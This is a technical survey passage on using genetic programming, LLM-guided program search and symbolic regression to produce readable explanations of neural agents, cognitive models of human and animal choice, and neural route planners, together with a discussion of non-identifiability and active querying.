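Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, evolved programs to imitate an agent that searches for the exit of a maze. The agent sees a five-by-five area of cells and can move forward, turn left or turn right. The programs are written in a small language with if-statements, Boolean operators and functions that check whether a cell contains a wall, an empty space or the exit. Each function accepts only certain types of input, so the search cannot generate meaningless comparisons, such as comparing a direction with a wall.

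The search scores each program on recorded sequences of the agent's observations and actions:

fitness = 1 / (1 + N − S + 0.025 · size)

Here N is the number of sequences and S is the number that the program reproduces in full, without any mistakes. Reproducing one more sequence offsets up to 40 extra program elements, since 40 · 0.025 = 1.

This strict test limits the problem of compounding errors. If the maze has no random events, a program that matches every action in a recorded run will follow the same path when it controls the agent from the same starting point, but it may still make mistakes from a different one.

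The search begins with sequences of three steps and moves on to longer ones after ten generations, or sooner if it already imitates 95 percent of the data. At each stage, a tool called Stitch looks for fragments that recur in successful programs and adds them to the language as new functions. One function checks for a wall directly in front of the agent. Another turns left if a condition holds and otherwise moves forward. A program can then express "turn left at a wall, otherwise go forward" with three elements: these two functions and the agent's view of the maze.

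Eberhardinger and colleagues repeated the search without this library to measure its effect. The library improved accuracy by almost 10 percent on short sequences and usually helped on sequences of 10 to 80 steps, but it made results worse on longer ones. When they did not limit the number of new functions, the search never reached sequences of 45 steps. They suspect that functions learned from short sequences provide shortcuts that the search cannot later abandon. A fragment can recur because it is easy to find, so its presence in the library does not show that the agent uses the same concept.

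The evolutionary search was also much faster than the alternatives, taking about 14 minutes in total for sequences of three to nine steps. Exhaustive enumeration took 208 minutes, and DreamCoder, which uses a neural network to guide enumeration, took 295. Both were more accurate on sequences of up to about 35 steps, but the evolutionary search could imitate sequences twice as long as DreamCoder could. A fine-tuned language model, CodeT5, took 534 minutes with a library and did worse on long sequences. CodeT5 dates from 2021, so this comparison is out of date for language models.

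Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that programs for short sequences can give false explanations. If the agent moves forward three times in a corridor, many programs will reproduce those moves, including some that check cells the agent did not use. Longer sequences rule out more of these programs. A more direct test would be to change one of those cells and see whether the agent's action changes. Their programs explain parts of the agent's runs, and extracting one program for its entire behavior is a goal for future work.

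### Searching without a population

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) improves a single program instead of evolving a population. In each round, it tries many small replacements for every part of the program and keeps the best result. It also uses DAgger, which the evolutionary searches of Hein, Eberhardinger, Dutta and their colleagues did not. When the target was a network that swings up a pendulum, the fourth round produced

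torque = sin θ · cos(exp(sign(ω + e^(2 cos θ) − 1)))

where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity, as before. The program looks hard to interpret, but the sign function returns only 1 or −1 (apart from the rare case of exactly zero), so the cosine takes only two values. The program is therefore equivalent to a simple rule:

if ω + e^(2 cos θ) > 1, torque = −0.91 sin θ; otherwise, torque = 0.93 sin θ

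Near the top, e^(2 cos θ) is about 7.4, so the torque opposes the tilt unless the pendulum is moving fast in the negative direction. Near the bottom, the torque's direction depends on whether ω is above about 0.86.

By round 56, the program had grown to 121 elements. It resembled the network more closely but controlled the pendulum only slightly better. The short program is the obvious choice for someone who needs a readable controller, because a person would learn little from reading the long one.

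VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines DAgger with decision trees. A standard algorithm grows each tree one split at a time. As Kohler and colleagues describe it, the method gives each state s a weight of

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward the target can expect from that state, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a first. Suppose V(s) is 10. If the worst action would reduce the expected reward to 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If it would reduce it to −40, the weight is 50. The tree therefore concentrates on decisions where a mistake is expensive.

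In Kohler and colleagues' tests, this weighting gave the best results on Atari games, although the trees and other simple policies still did not match the original networks on average. The weighting requires a target that estimates the value of each action, and many trained agents do not. Its drawback for explanation is that the tree may misrepresent the target's behavior in states where the choice of action makes little difference to the reward. An evolutionary search could include the same weights in its fitness function, with the same advantage and drawback.

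### Recent tests on agents

A trained network can now outperform evolutionary search at writing short policies. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-life*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) studied simulated creatures that move around a grid and eat grass. Each creature has a 300-weight network that takes 11 inputs and selects one of five actions. The researchers fitted policies to 243 creatures, using each network's actions on 512 random inputs, and tested the policies on another 512.

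They compared a genetic algorithm with a transformer that they had trained on 450,100 random formulas and their outputs. At its faster setting, the transformer took 0.63 seconds per creature, and on average its formulas were more accurate than those the genetic algorithm found in 45 minutes. The transformer first needed about 28 hours of training on one graphics processor, so it would start to save time over 45-minute searches after 38 creatures.

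In a preliminary experiment, the transformer described one creature with the formula

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

Under this formula, the creature moves left, up or right, whichever direction has the most grass. If its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds all three grass values, it moves down. The formula matched 509 of the 512 actions without using the amount of grass below the creature, an omission that would be hard to notice in a list of 300 weights. Wang and colleagues consider these formulas easier to read than decision trees, but they did not test this with readers.

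The high accuracy was measured on random inputs, where an age of 0.9 is as common as 0.1 and is unrelated to the surroundings. A living creature encounters a different mix of situations. The 243 creatures in the main comparison were also unusually easy to describe, because the researchers had kept only long-lived creatures that made the energy-maximizing choice at least 75 percent of the time. Running the formula in place of the network would show whether creatures controlled by each live similar lives.

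*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also generates formulas without a population. It explains agents that manage mobile networks by training a neural network to write expressions that match the agents' decisions.

Researchers have not found short explanations for some agents. The agents in *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* choose weights that determine how a solver orders the terms of polynomial equations. On one family of problems from biology, they reduced the estimated amount of computation by about 71 percent compared with a standard ordering. The researchers tried to imitate such agents with formulas and with soft decision trees, which blend their branches instead of choosing one. The results suggested that the agents rely on a fairly small part of the input, but neither the formulas nor the trees captured their full behavior.

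The researchers interpret this as evidence that the agents exploit complicated geometric structure. It could also mean that the primitive set lacked a necessary operation or that the search missed a good formula. Dividing the behavior among several programs might help, as in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (2026), where a language model writes new programs for cases that all the existing ones get wrong. To test the search, researchers could replace the agent with a known rule of similar complexity and see whether the same procedure recovers it.

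## Search in which a language model writes the variations

Most of the searches described so far change candidates at random. A language model can instead read a program and its score, then write a revision aimed at a particular weakness. But it can also write a convincing program that doesn't work. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper that introduced FunSearch, notes that language models tend to confabulate. FunSearch therefore uses the model in an evolutionary search in which an automatic evaluator runs and scores every program.

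### What the language model contributes

A typical request contains a description of the task, a parent program, a few earlier programs and all their scores, along with an instruction to change the parent so that its score rises. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes DataDIVER, which varies the instructions at random. Sometimes the model must combine the strengths of the programs shown, which resembles crossover. Other times it must supply an idea that is common in the research literature but missing from those programs.

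The model writes ordinary Python, so the researcher doesn't have to list the primitives in advance. This matters most when behavior depends on something that nobody recorded. A rat's choice between two options depends on what it expects from each, but the data contain only its choices and rewards. Ordinary symbolic regression needs recorded values of the quantity that the formula will compute. A program can create its own internal variables, update them after every trial and use them to predict the next choice.

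Language models also write comments and give variables names such as "learning rate" or "perseveration" (a tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward). These names make it easier to connect a program with existing theories, but they can mislead, because a variable called "learning rate" may do something quite different once the search has fitted it. A model trained on the literature may also reproduce a memorized equation instead of finding one in the data.

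### An outer search and an inner fit

Consider a simple program for a rat that chooses between left and right:

```
chance of left = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · (value[left] − value[right])))
value[choice]  = value[choice] + a · (reward − value[choice])
```

The first line turns two internal values into a prediction. After the rat chooses, the second line moves the value of the chosen option toward the reward. Suppose both values start at 0 and b is 2. After one reward of 1 on the left, a rat with a = 0.5 values the left at 0.5 and chooses it again with 73 percent probability. For a rat with a = 0.1, the probability is 55 percent.

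A language model might add a third line, value[other] = d · value[other], so that the rat gradually forgets what it learned about the option it did not choose. The outer loop of the search determines whether the program includes this line. For each version of the program, an inner loop uses gradient descent to find the values of a, b and d that best fit each animal, so all the animals are modeled by the same program with different parameter values.

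The score that the inner loop returns to the outer loop is usually the normalized likelihood,

exp((1/T) · Σₜ ln pₜ)

where T is the number of trials and pₜ is the probability that the program gave to the choice the animal actually made on trial t. If these probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.54. Random guessing between two options would score 0.5.

For most of its datasets, DataDIVER fits the parameters to half of each subject's sessions, scores them on the other half and then swaps the halves. It also evolves programs on only half of the subjects and keeps the rest for the final evaluation. The parameter fitting serves the same purpose as BFGS in PySR and, like PySR, DataDIVER repeats each fit from several random starting points.

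### Learning in people, rats, flies and monkeys

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) introduced CogFunSearch, which adapts FunSearch to this problem. The data came from 862 people, 20 rats and 347 fruit flies that repeatedly chose between options and received rewards. Experts had already worked hard to model each dataset by hand, but for all three species the evolved programs predicted choices better than the best expert model. However, Kasenberg and colleagues report that language-model searches before theirs had not predicted behavior as well as recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one trial to the next and are hard to interpret.

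DataDIVER uses AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model. Kasenberg and colleagues applied it to five datasets. In the first stage, the search selects programs only for fit, regardless of their size. The table compares the resulting programs with the expert models and with recurrent networks, in percentage points of normalized likelihood on subjects not used in the search.

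| Subjects and task | Compared with expert model | Compared with recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing among four keys for points | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats choosing between two ports | +0.50 | No significant difference |
| Flies choosing between two odors | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys choosing among three images, some of them new | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats whose choice leads to a reward through a random intermediate step | +1.4 | +0.17 |

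The network did worse than the expert model on the monkey data, probably because that dataset is small, so beating the network there means less. The improvement over earlier searches may come from AlphaEvolve, from newer language models or from a longer search, and the comparison does not separate these causes.

The best-fitting programs are poor explanations. On average their Halstead effort, the estimate of the work needed to read a program, was 12.7 times that of the expert models. A second stage therefore asks the language model to simplify the programs and rejects any program whose fit falls below

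floor = s_B + α · (s* − s_B)

where s_B is the expert model's score, s* is the best score the search has found, and α is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. With α = 0.5, a program may give up half of the improvement over the expert model. The simplest programs found at this setting had about a tenth of the effort of the best-fitting ones, and less effort than the expert models. Another language model then rewrote the programs to make them more readable, and an automatic test compared outputs on random inputs to check that their behavior had not changed.

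Kasenberg and colleagues found the programs from the lowest floor easy to understand, but often could not fully understand those from the highest. Across both stages, 54 of 58 evolved programs fitted significantly better than the corresponding expert model. Simplification therefore preserved much of the benefit. The researchers also combined the main ideas from each dataset's programs by hand into a single program, so the final account is partly their own work.

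One idea from the human data contradicts the usual theory of learning. Suppose a person's estimate for key A starts at 50 points, and A gives 80 and then 50. Under the standard rule with a = 0.5, the estimate rises to 65 and then falls to 57.5. If A had given 20 and then 50, the estimate would have ended at 42.5. The standard rule therefore predicts that the person is more likely to stay with A in the first case. In the discovered account, the latest reward replaces the old estimate, so the estimate for A is 50 in both cases. The estimates for the other keys drift toward the average of recent rewards, which is higher in the first case. This account therefore predicts that the person is less likely to stay with A in the first case.

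Kasenberg and colleagues checked this with a separate regression and found that only the most recent reward encouraged people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards encouraged them to switch. Reading the code alone would not have revealed this, because the evolved programs seemed to contain the standard gradual update. They found that simple replacement was enough when they automatically removed or simplified parts of the programs.

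Two programs also contained a rule that erases the tendency to repeat a choice as soon as the person picks something else. This rule predicts that, beyond a certain length, a longer run of the same choice makes the person less likely to return to it after a single switch. Standard models predict the opposite, and the data again matched the programs' prediction.

For the monkeys, eight of nine programs kept the attraction of a new image separate from the reward expected from it. Earlier models added a bonus to a new image's expected reward, and this bonus faded at the same rate as other reward information. These models consistently underestimated the monkeys' initial preference for new images.

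The checks show that the programs captured real regularities that the expert models had missed. The checks are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the researchers looked for each pattern in the same dataset that the idea came from, and a different program could produce the same patterns. Kasenberg and colleagues call their programs candidate hypotheses and suggest testing them with new behavioral experiments or by looking for the proposed variables in brain recordings.

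### Rock-paper-scissors

The same kind of search can compare people with language models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing dataset of 129,087 rock-paper-scissors choices by 411 people. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple computer opponents. Some opponents usually followed a fixed pattern, such as playing the move that beats their own previous one, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves. Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B) each made 90,000 choices under closely matched conditions.

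All the language models except GPT OSS 120B won more often than people against the opponents with fixed patterns. The models reached a high win rate sooner, although people eventually did about as well against the patterns that people could exploit. To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that predict each player's next move. The starting program, which was also the simplest of three baselines, gave every move a probability of one third, the optimal play according to game theory. The second baseline, an extended model from behavioral game theory, learned how attractive each move was after every combination of the two players' last two moves. The third was a recurrent network.

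The evolved programs predicted all five kinds of player better than the game-theory model did. They matched the network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it for the other three language models. To get an explanation, Wang and colleagues took the Pareto front of predictive score and Halstead effort, kept the programs whose normalized likelihood was within 0.005 of the best, and chose the simplest of these rather than the most accurate.

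All the chosen programs learn which moves have paid off and also predict the opponent's next move. They differ in how much detail they keep about the opponent:

| Player | Record of the opponent's moves | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent played each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move followed each previous move (3×3) | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | A 3×3×3 table | 27 |

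Suppose an opponent always plays rock, then paper, then scissors. The three-entry record shows only that each move occurs a third of the time, which doesn't help the player choose a move. The nine-entry record shows that paper always follows rock, so after rock the player should choose scissors. Wang and colleagues suggest that more detailed opponent models explain the higher win rates.

The program for people can still learn by trial and error that scissors wins in the round after the opponent plays rock, although it may need more rounds to learn this. Its other component stores the value of each move separately for every combination of the two players' previous moves. This fits the finding that people learned more slowly but often caught up. A direct test would be to reduce the opponent model in Gemini's program to three entries and see whether the simulated player then wins at the human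 rate.

The 0.005 rule also affects the result. Suppose the best program has a normalized likelihood of 0.450 and a simpler one has 0.445. Over a single game of 300 rounds, the observed choices are (0.450/0.445)³⁰⁰, or about 29, times as likely under the best program. Across hundreds of games, the evidence for that program would be overwhelming, yet the rule would still favor the simpler one. A three-entry model for people therefore means that more detail improved predictions by less than the chosen threshold, and people may still keep more detail than the model includes.

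The human program also describes an average over 411 people. If some of them tracked sequences and others did not, the single program that best fits the group might have a simple opponent model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program does not capture individual differences and that experts would probably play in more sophisticated ways.

A test across players is better evidence that people and language models differ in some way, because it does not depend on how a reader interprets the code. When Wang and colleagues refitted each program's parameters to the other players' data, the program for people predicted language models worse than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 were nearly interchangeable. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses supported by their predictions, and do not claim that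 the programs describe how people or language models decide. They propose looking inside the language models for the quantities in the programs.

### A bank of programs for route planners

A single program may be too small to explain a target that uses different strategies at different times. *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* uses a bank of programs to explain POMO and LEHD, two neural route planners that choose one stop at a time. In the traveling salesman problem (TSP), the planners look for a short round trip through a set of cities. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), a vehicle with limited capacity serves customers and returns to a depot when necessary.

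Each program in the bank expresses one rule, such as a preference for isolated cities, and gives every possible next stop a probability. A small neural network, the router, decides how much weight each program gets in the current situation. The surrogate's prediction is

π(stop | s) = Σₘ wₘ(s) · Vₘ(stop | s)

where s is the current situation, wₘ is the weight of program m, and Vₘ is its probability for the stop. Suppose one program gives city A a probability of 0.8 and city B 0.2, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.9. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the surrogate gives A 0.31 and B 0.69, so it goes to B.

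Gradient descent trains the router. To improve the programs, a language model receives situations in which a heavily weighted program favored the wrong stop, writes a critique and revises the code. When progress stalls, the model writes new programs for situations that every existing program gets wrong, and the method removes programs that add little. This resembles editing from written feedback more than classical evolution, because the programs in the bank work together and the method usually revises a program in place instead of breeding competing versions.

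The surrogate chose the same next stop as the planner in 94 to 95 percent of cases on TSP and 85 to 87 percent on CVRP. On TSP, going to the nearest unvisited city already matches about 83 percent of local decisions in good tours. Single programs that coding agents wrote and tuned with GPT-6 or Fable 5.1 reached about 85 percent on TSP and 64 to 69 percent on CVRP. The bank therefore matched many of the planner's decisions that a simpler rule misses, although it also had the advantage of a trained neural router.

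A surrogate that agrees with the planner on 94 percent of choices has about a 0.2 percent chance of matching every choice in a 100-city tour, assuming its errors are independent. Its routes can still be almost as short. When both systems took their top-ranked stop at each step, the surrogate's routes were 2.6 to 3.9 percent longer than the planner's. When both could search over several routes, the gap fell to 0.3 percent or less on TSP and about 1 to 2 percent on CVRP.

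The researchers tested the rules by changing the situations. If the surrogate prefers a city because it is isolated, making the city less isolated should weaken that preference. They compared the effects of such changes with those of matched control changes, in both the surrogate and the original planner. The table gives the average drop in the log-odds of choosing the city, where a drop of 1 divides the odds by about 2.7.

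| Weakened property | Target | Surrogate | Planner | Planner cases in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City lies at the edge of the map | POMO, TSP | 1.09 | 9.57 | 84% |
| City is isolated | LEHD, TSP | 0.54 | 1.47 | 76% |
| Customer lies on the way back to the depot | POMO, CVRP | 3.14 | 9.79 | 83% |

The planners usually responded in the predicted direction, which is better evidence than agreement on recorded routes. Their responses were much larger than the surrogate's, partly because the planners assign most choices probabilities near 0 or 1, where small changes in probability produce large changes in log-odds. In roughly a fifth of the cases, the planner did not respond as predicted. The paper concludes that the explanations partially reflect the planners' behavior.

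Removing the program with the highest weight from the bank usually changed the surrogate's choice, while removing a random one rarely did. This shows that the highest-weighted program drives the surrogate's decision. The planner contains no such programs, so the test doesn't show how the planner decides.

Shorter programs worked almost as well on 100-city TSP. Limiting the size of each program and then pruning reduced POMO's bank from 537 statements to 51 and LEHD's from 419 to 49. With route search, the gap in route length to the planner rose from 0.03 to 0.58 percent for POMO and from 0.17 to 0.33 percent for LEHD. These gaps measure route quality, not how closely the programs match the planner's choices.

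Readable code also let the researchers repair a failure. When all the cities lay in a narrow diagonal band, the surrogate kept choosing nearby cities and left none for the return trip, so the tour ended with a long jump back to the start. The researchers added penalties for distance and three programs that steer the tour out along one side of the band and back along the other. Without route search, these additions cut the surrogate's excess tour length over a strong conventional solver from 24.2 to 7.0 percent. The planner's excess was 38.2 percent, and adding the same preference to its outputs reduced it only to 36.9 percent.

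The repair produced a better route planner but did not explain the original one any better. The surrogate's success on larger problems does not improve the explanation either. On 500-city tours, the surrogate for POMO found routes about 15 percent shorter than POMO's own, so someone who used it to predict how POMO handles large problems would be too optimistic.

The router remains the least interpretable part. A reader can see that the program for isolated cities received the most weight at some step, but not why. The programs also matter. For POMO on 100-city tours, training only a router over a fixed bank written by experts left a 16 percent gap in tour length, compared with 3.8 percent for the evolved bank. A full explanation would have to replace the router with readable rules, which the researchers expect would need to be fairly expressive to preserve the surrogate's accuracy.

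### Whether evolution earns its cost

A language model can also improve a program without an evolving population. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several approaches, giving each search 600,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) per problem. That many tokens cost about four dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 40 main problems came from programming contests where the problems have no known exact solution and better programs earn more points.

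In independent refinement, the model writes a program from the problem statement, revises it for up to six turns using test results, and then starts again from scratch. In best-of-N, the model writes many programs and never revises any. ShinkaEvolve, adapted for the comparison, keeps an archive of programs and includes several of them in each request to the model. FlashEvolve is the researchers' own variant of refinement, in which later attempts usually start from the best program so far.

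| Search | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve (adapted) | 27 | 1402 |

Programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve request that included them, leaving fewer tokens for writing and testing new programs. Token use per program was only part of the problem. In a related comparison, ShinkaEvolve tested 47 programs with twice the tokens and still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. OpenEvolve, another system with an archive, scored about 200 points below both kinds of refinement.

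Xu and colleagues used their own adaptations of the two archive systems and a fairly small search budget, so archives might do better in longer searches. The result is also weaker evidence against evolutionary search in general than against archives, because refinement still varies a program, tests it and keeps the better version, much like an evolutionary search with one parent and one offspring.

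Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *AgenticEvolve* for a system that does have an archive. Each of its populations has a language-model agent that keeps a continuous record of its work and can write and run its own experiments between official evaluations. The researchers tested the system on 12 problems that required recovering a known equation from data. All the language-model systems used the same model, and every method ran once per problem.

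| Method | Population or archive | Agent's own experiments | Equations recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | Yes | Yes | 11 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | Yes | No | 6 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | No | Yes | 6 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | Yes | No | 3 | $111.34 |
| PySR | Yes | No | 1 | – |

"Recovered" includes equations with extra terms too small to matter. Removing the experiments from AgenticEvolve while keeping its evolutionary parts cost it five equations, so experimentation clearly helped. One problem shows how. The correct equation describes a population P whose growth rate rises and falls over time:

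dP/dt = P · (a + bP + c · sin ωt)

The standard fitting procedure settled on a wrong frequency ω, which made the correct structure look almost useless. AgenticEvolve's language-model agents improved this inner fit as well as the outer search. They tried many frequencies, fitted a, b and c for each, and kept the frequency with the smallest error. Two of the three agents submitted the correct structure on their first attempt.

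The benefit of evolution is less clear. SR-Scientist, which also runs experiments but has no population, recovered only six equations. However, it differs from AgenticEvolve in other ways, such as how it organizes its attempts. AgenticEvolve's populations also had little time to evolve, since most agents stopped after 2 to 21 submissions. A fairer test would give the same agents the same experiments but no archive and no exchange of programs. On two separate algorithm-design tasks, Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between AgenticEvolve without experiments and OpenEvolve.

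Neither study used search to explain a trained system. Xu and colleagues' result applies only partly to that task, because their tasks reward a single best program. Explaining a system requires a choice of programs at different levels of complexity, which an archive provides. DataDIVER, for example, begins its simplification stage with the whole Pareto front from the first stage. Generating tokens is also only part of the computation in such work, because every new program requires another round of parameter fitting for each subject. Testing twice as many programs may therefore be less of an advantage than it is in a programming contest.

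Peng and colleagues' task is closer to explaining learned behavior, since their search also fits short expressions to data. But each of their problems had a true equation, and a trained network may not have one. Experiments could be even more useful with a network, because an agent could test it on new inputs instead of analyzing a fixed dataset.

A much smaller search has also worked on human behavior. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) has a language model write three cognitive models in each of ten rounds and returns a score for fit and simplicity after each round. These 30 candidates were enough to match or beat published models. A DataDIVER run takes up to 100,000 steps in its first stage alone, but it aims to match a neural network, which is a higher standard. Running both methods on the same choices, with equal limits on tokens and parameter fitting, would show how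 much of the longer search is needed to explain those choices.

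## When several explanations fit equally well

When the evidence supports several explanations equally well, a longer or better search cannot show which one is correct. This problem, called non-identifiability, would remain even if the search found every formula that fits, so it is separate from the problems of searches that fail or that return a different formula with each random seed.

### Four kinds of tie

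Some explanations are the same function written differently. The formulas x·x + x and x·(x + 1) give the same output for every x, so no test of the controller's outputs can tell them apart. Either formula is fine for describing behavior, but it would be a mistake to read x·x + x as a list of steps and conclude that the controller squares its input before adding.

Other explanations agree only on the inputs that the researcher happened to sample. The example controller has four recorded points, at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2. For any constant k, the formula

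x·x + x + k · (x + 1) · x · (x − 1) · (x − 2)

matches x·x + x at all four, because one of the added factors is zero at each. Its loss is 0.0075 whatever the value of k. At x = 3, the added term is k · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1 = 24k, so with k = 1 the formula gives 36 where x·x + x gives 12. Even k = 0.01 raises the output at x = 10 from 110 to 189. A query at x = 3 would determine k, but a new term with the further factor (x − 3) would then be zero at all five points. A finite number of queries can rule out particular rivals but never all of them.

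Internal quantities have no fixed units or coordinates. The simple program for a rat's choices multiplies the difference between two internal values by b. If rewards counted double, every internal value would double, and halving b would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so we cannot infer the size of these values from the choices. Similarly, the messages in the graph networks had no fixed coordinates, because each network could compute a different mixture of the force's components.

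Finally, different mechanisms can produce identical behavior. The function XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both," or as "A without B, or B without A." A researcher can test all four possible inputs and still not know which procedure the network uses. Only the intermediate results differ. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "both" are 1, while "A without B" and "B without A" are 0. The evidence therefore has to come from inside the network, as it did for the transformers that predicted orbits.

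### The quantity behind a classifier's decision

A classifier's answers leave its internal quantity especially open, because each answer shows only on which side of a threshold the input falls. Suppose a network accepts an input when x₁² + 2x₂² > 1. Cubing both sides gives a different quantity but exactly the same decisions. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, groups such quantities into an equivalence class. If g is a readable formula, its class contains every function

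f(x) = φ(g(x))

where φ is smooth and invertible, so that anyone who knows f can work out g and the reverse. Training may produce an f with a very complicated φ, which no short formula would match. Wetzel's method therefore searches for any readable member of the class.

Gradients make it possible to recognize a member without knowing φ. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x)

At each point, φ′ is a single number. If φ is increasing, this number changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. For g = x₁² + 2x₂² at the point (1, 1), the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of g³ is (54, 108). Dividing either gradient by its length gives (0.447, 0.894).

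Wetzel removes the network's final step, which squeezes the output to between 0 and 1, and computes gradients at the data points, leaving out those where the network is almost certain. PySR then evolves formulas whose normalized gradients match the network's. Unlike a search that matches outputs, this method requires access to the network's gradients.

In one test, the true condition was x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 and the search returned 0.712x₁ + x₂ (the published formula has a minus sign, apparently by mistake). Squaring this and dividing by 0.712² gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the left side of the true condition.

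Another test used the condition A/B > 1, with A = x₁x₂ and B = (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)². The search returned A − B. Whenever B is positive, A/B > 1 and A − B > 0 are the same condition, so a network that sees only class labels could learn either quantity. Wetzel regards the result as a failure to learn the division and suggests that the search found an approximation, but A − B may describe this network correctly. A/B can stay at 2 while A − B changes, so the two are not in the same equivalence class, and labels therefore leave more freedom than the choice of φ.

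In Wetzel's last test, a formula could fit the data without describing what the network had learned. The products x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 or both below 1 in every example. A symbolic classifier fitted directly to the labels used x₁x₂ alone, while the gradient method found that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. These two formulas can disagree on inputs outside the data. For example, if x₁x₂ is 1.2 and x₃x₄ is 0.1, the single product is above its threshold of 1, but the sum is below 2, the threshold that would fit the data.

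The method doesn't recover the threshold. It also can't distinguish between functions of a single variable, because all increasing ones belong to the same class. Wetzel suggests finding φ afterward with an ordinary one-variable regression. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) extends the approach to internal variables, where different networks may learn the same concept, each with its own φ.

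### Several programs for one mistake

A person's single answer to a puzzle is consistent with far more explanations than the behavior of a network that can be queried on any input. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

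Their method, Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model takes this program and the wrong answer, and proposes edits to a few lines that might make the program produce that answer. The method then runs each edited program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, though up to two cells may differ in grids of ten or more cells.

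Like evolutionary search, this method varies programs and selects those that match behavior, but it has no generations. All 15 proposals for an answer start from the same correct program, and none becomes the parent of another. Selection is essentially a pass-or-fail test rather than a score that improves over time.

After removing near misses, copied grids and blank answers, LeGris and colleagues were left with 7,402 wrong attempts by people. The programs reproduced 3,636 of them, or 49.1 percent. They also reproduced 51.5 percent of the wrong attempts by the language model Qwen3.5-27B and 54 to 63 percent of those by GPT-OSS-120B, depending on its reasoning setting.

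The method found a median of two distinct programs for each distinct human error it reproduced. In one case, one program replaced a computed color with a fixed one, and another made the same change but also selected objects differently. Both gave the participant's answer. The real number is probably higher, because the method tries only 15 proposals and never moves far from the correct program.

Some puzzles are themselves ambiguous. In 1.7 percent of the reproduced human attempts, the program gives the right output for every example the person saw and differs from the official rule only on the test grid. These people may have found a rule that fits the examples as well as the official one.

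General conclusions can hold even if the exact program behind each answer is unknown. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs that reproduced human errors were on average 19.1 percent shorter than the correct programs. When the same method reproduced correct answers, its programs were only 5.2 percent shorter. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people often simplify the rule. But the method's edits could never make a program longer, so it would tend to miss people who made the rule too complicated.

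### Testing inputs on which candidates disagree

If the researcher can query the target again, they can choose inputs on which the candidates disagree. *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints* (Medina, Gangan and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called "query by committee," in which the committee is a set of formulas from the Pareto front. The computer evaluates these formulas on a pool of possible inputs and finds the input where their predictions differ most. The researcher records the true output for that input, adds it to the data and repeats the search.

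One measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by their mean. For three of the controller formulas, it gives:

| Candidate | x = 1.5 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·x + x | 3.75 | 12 | 110 |
| x·(1.055x + 0.927) | 3.76 | 12.28 | 114.8 |
| 0.05x³ + x² + 0.85x | 3.69 | 12.9 | 158.5 |
| Disagreement | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The next query should therefore be at x = 10, if the controller will ever receive such an input. In Medina and colleagues' test on a bell-shaped function, choosing points this way recovered the formula more often than adding the same number of random points.

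The committee has to be varied as well as accurate. *Active Learning in Genetic Programming* (2023) builds a committee of three to ten formulas by dividing the training data into clusters and picking formulas that do best on each cluster. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes a more direct approach from 2016, which searches for two well-fitting models whose predictions differ as much as possible.

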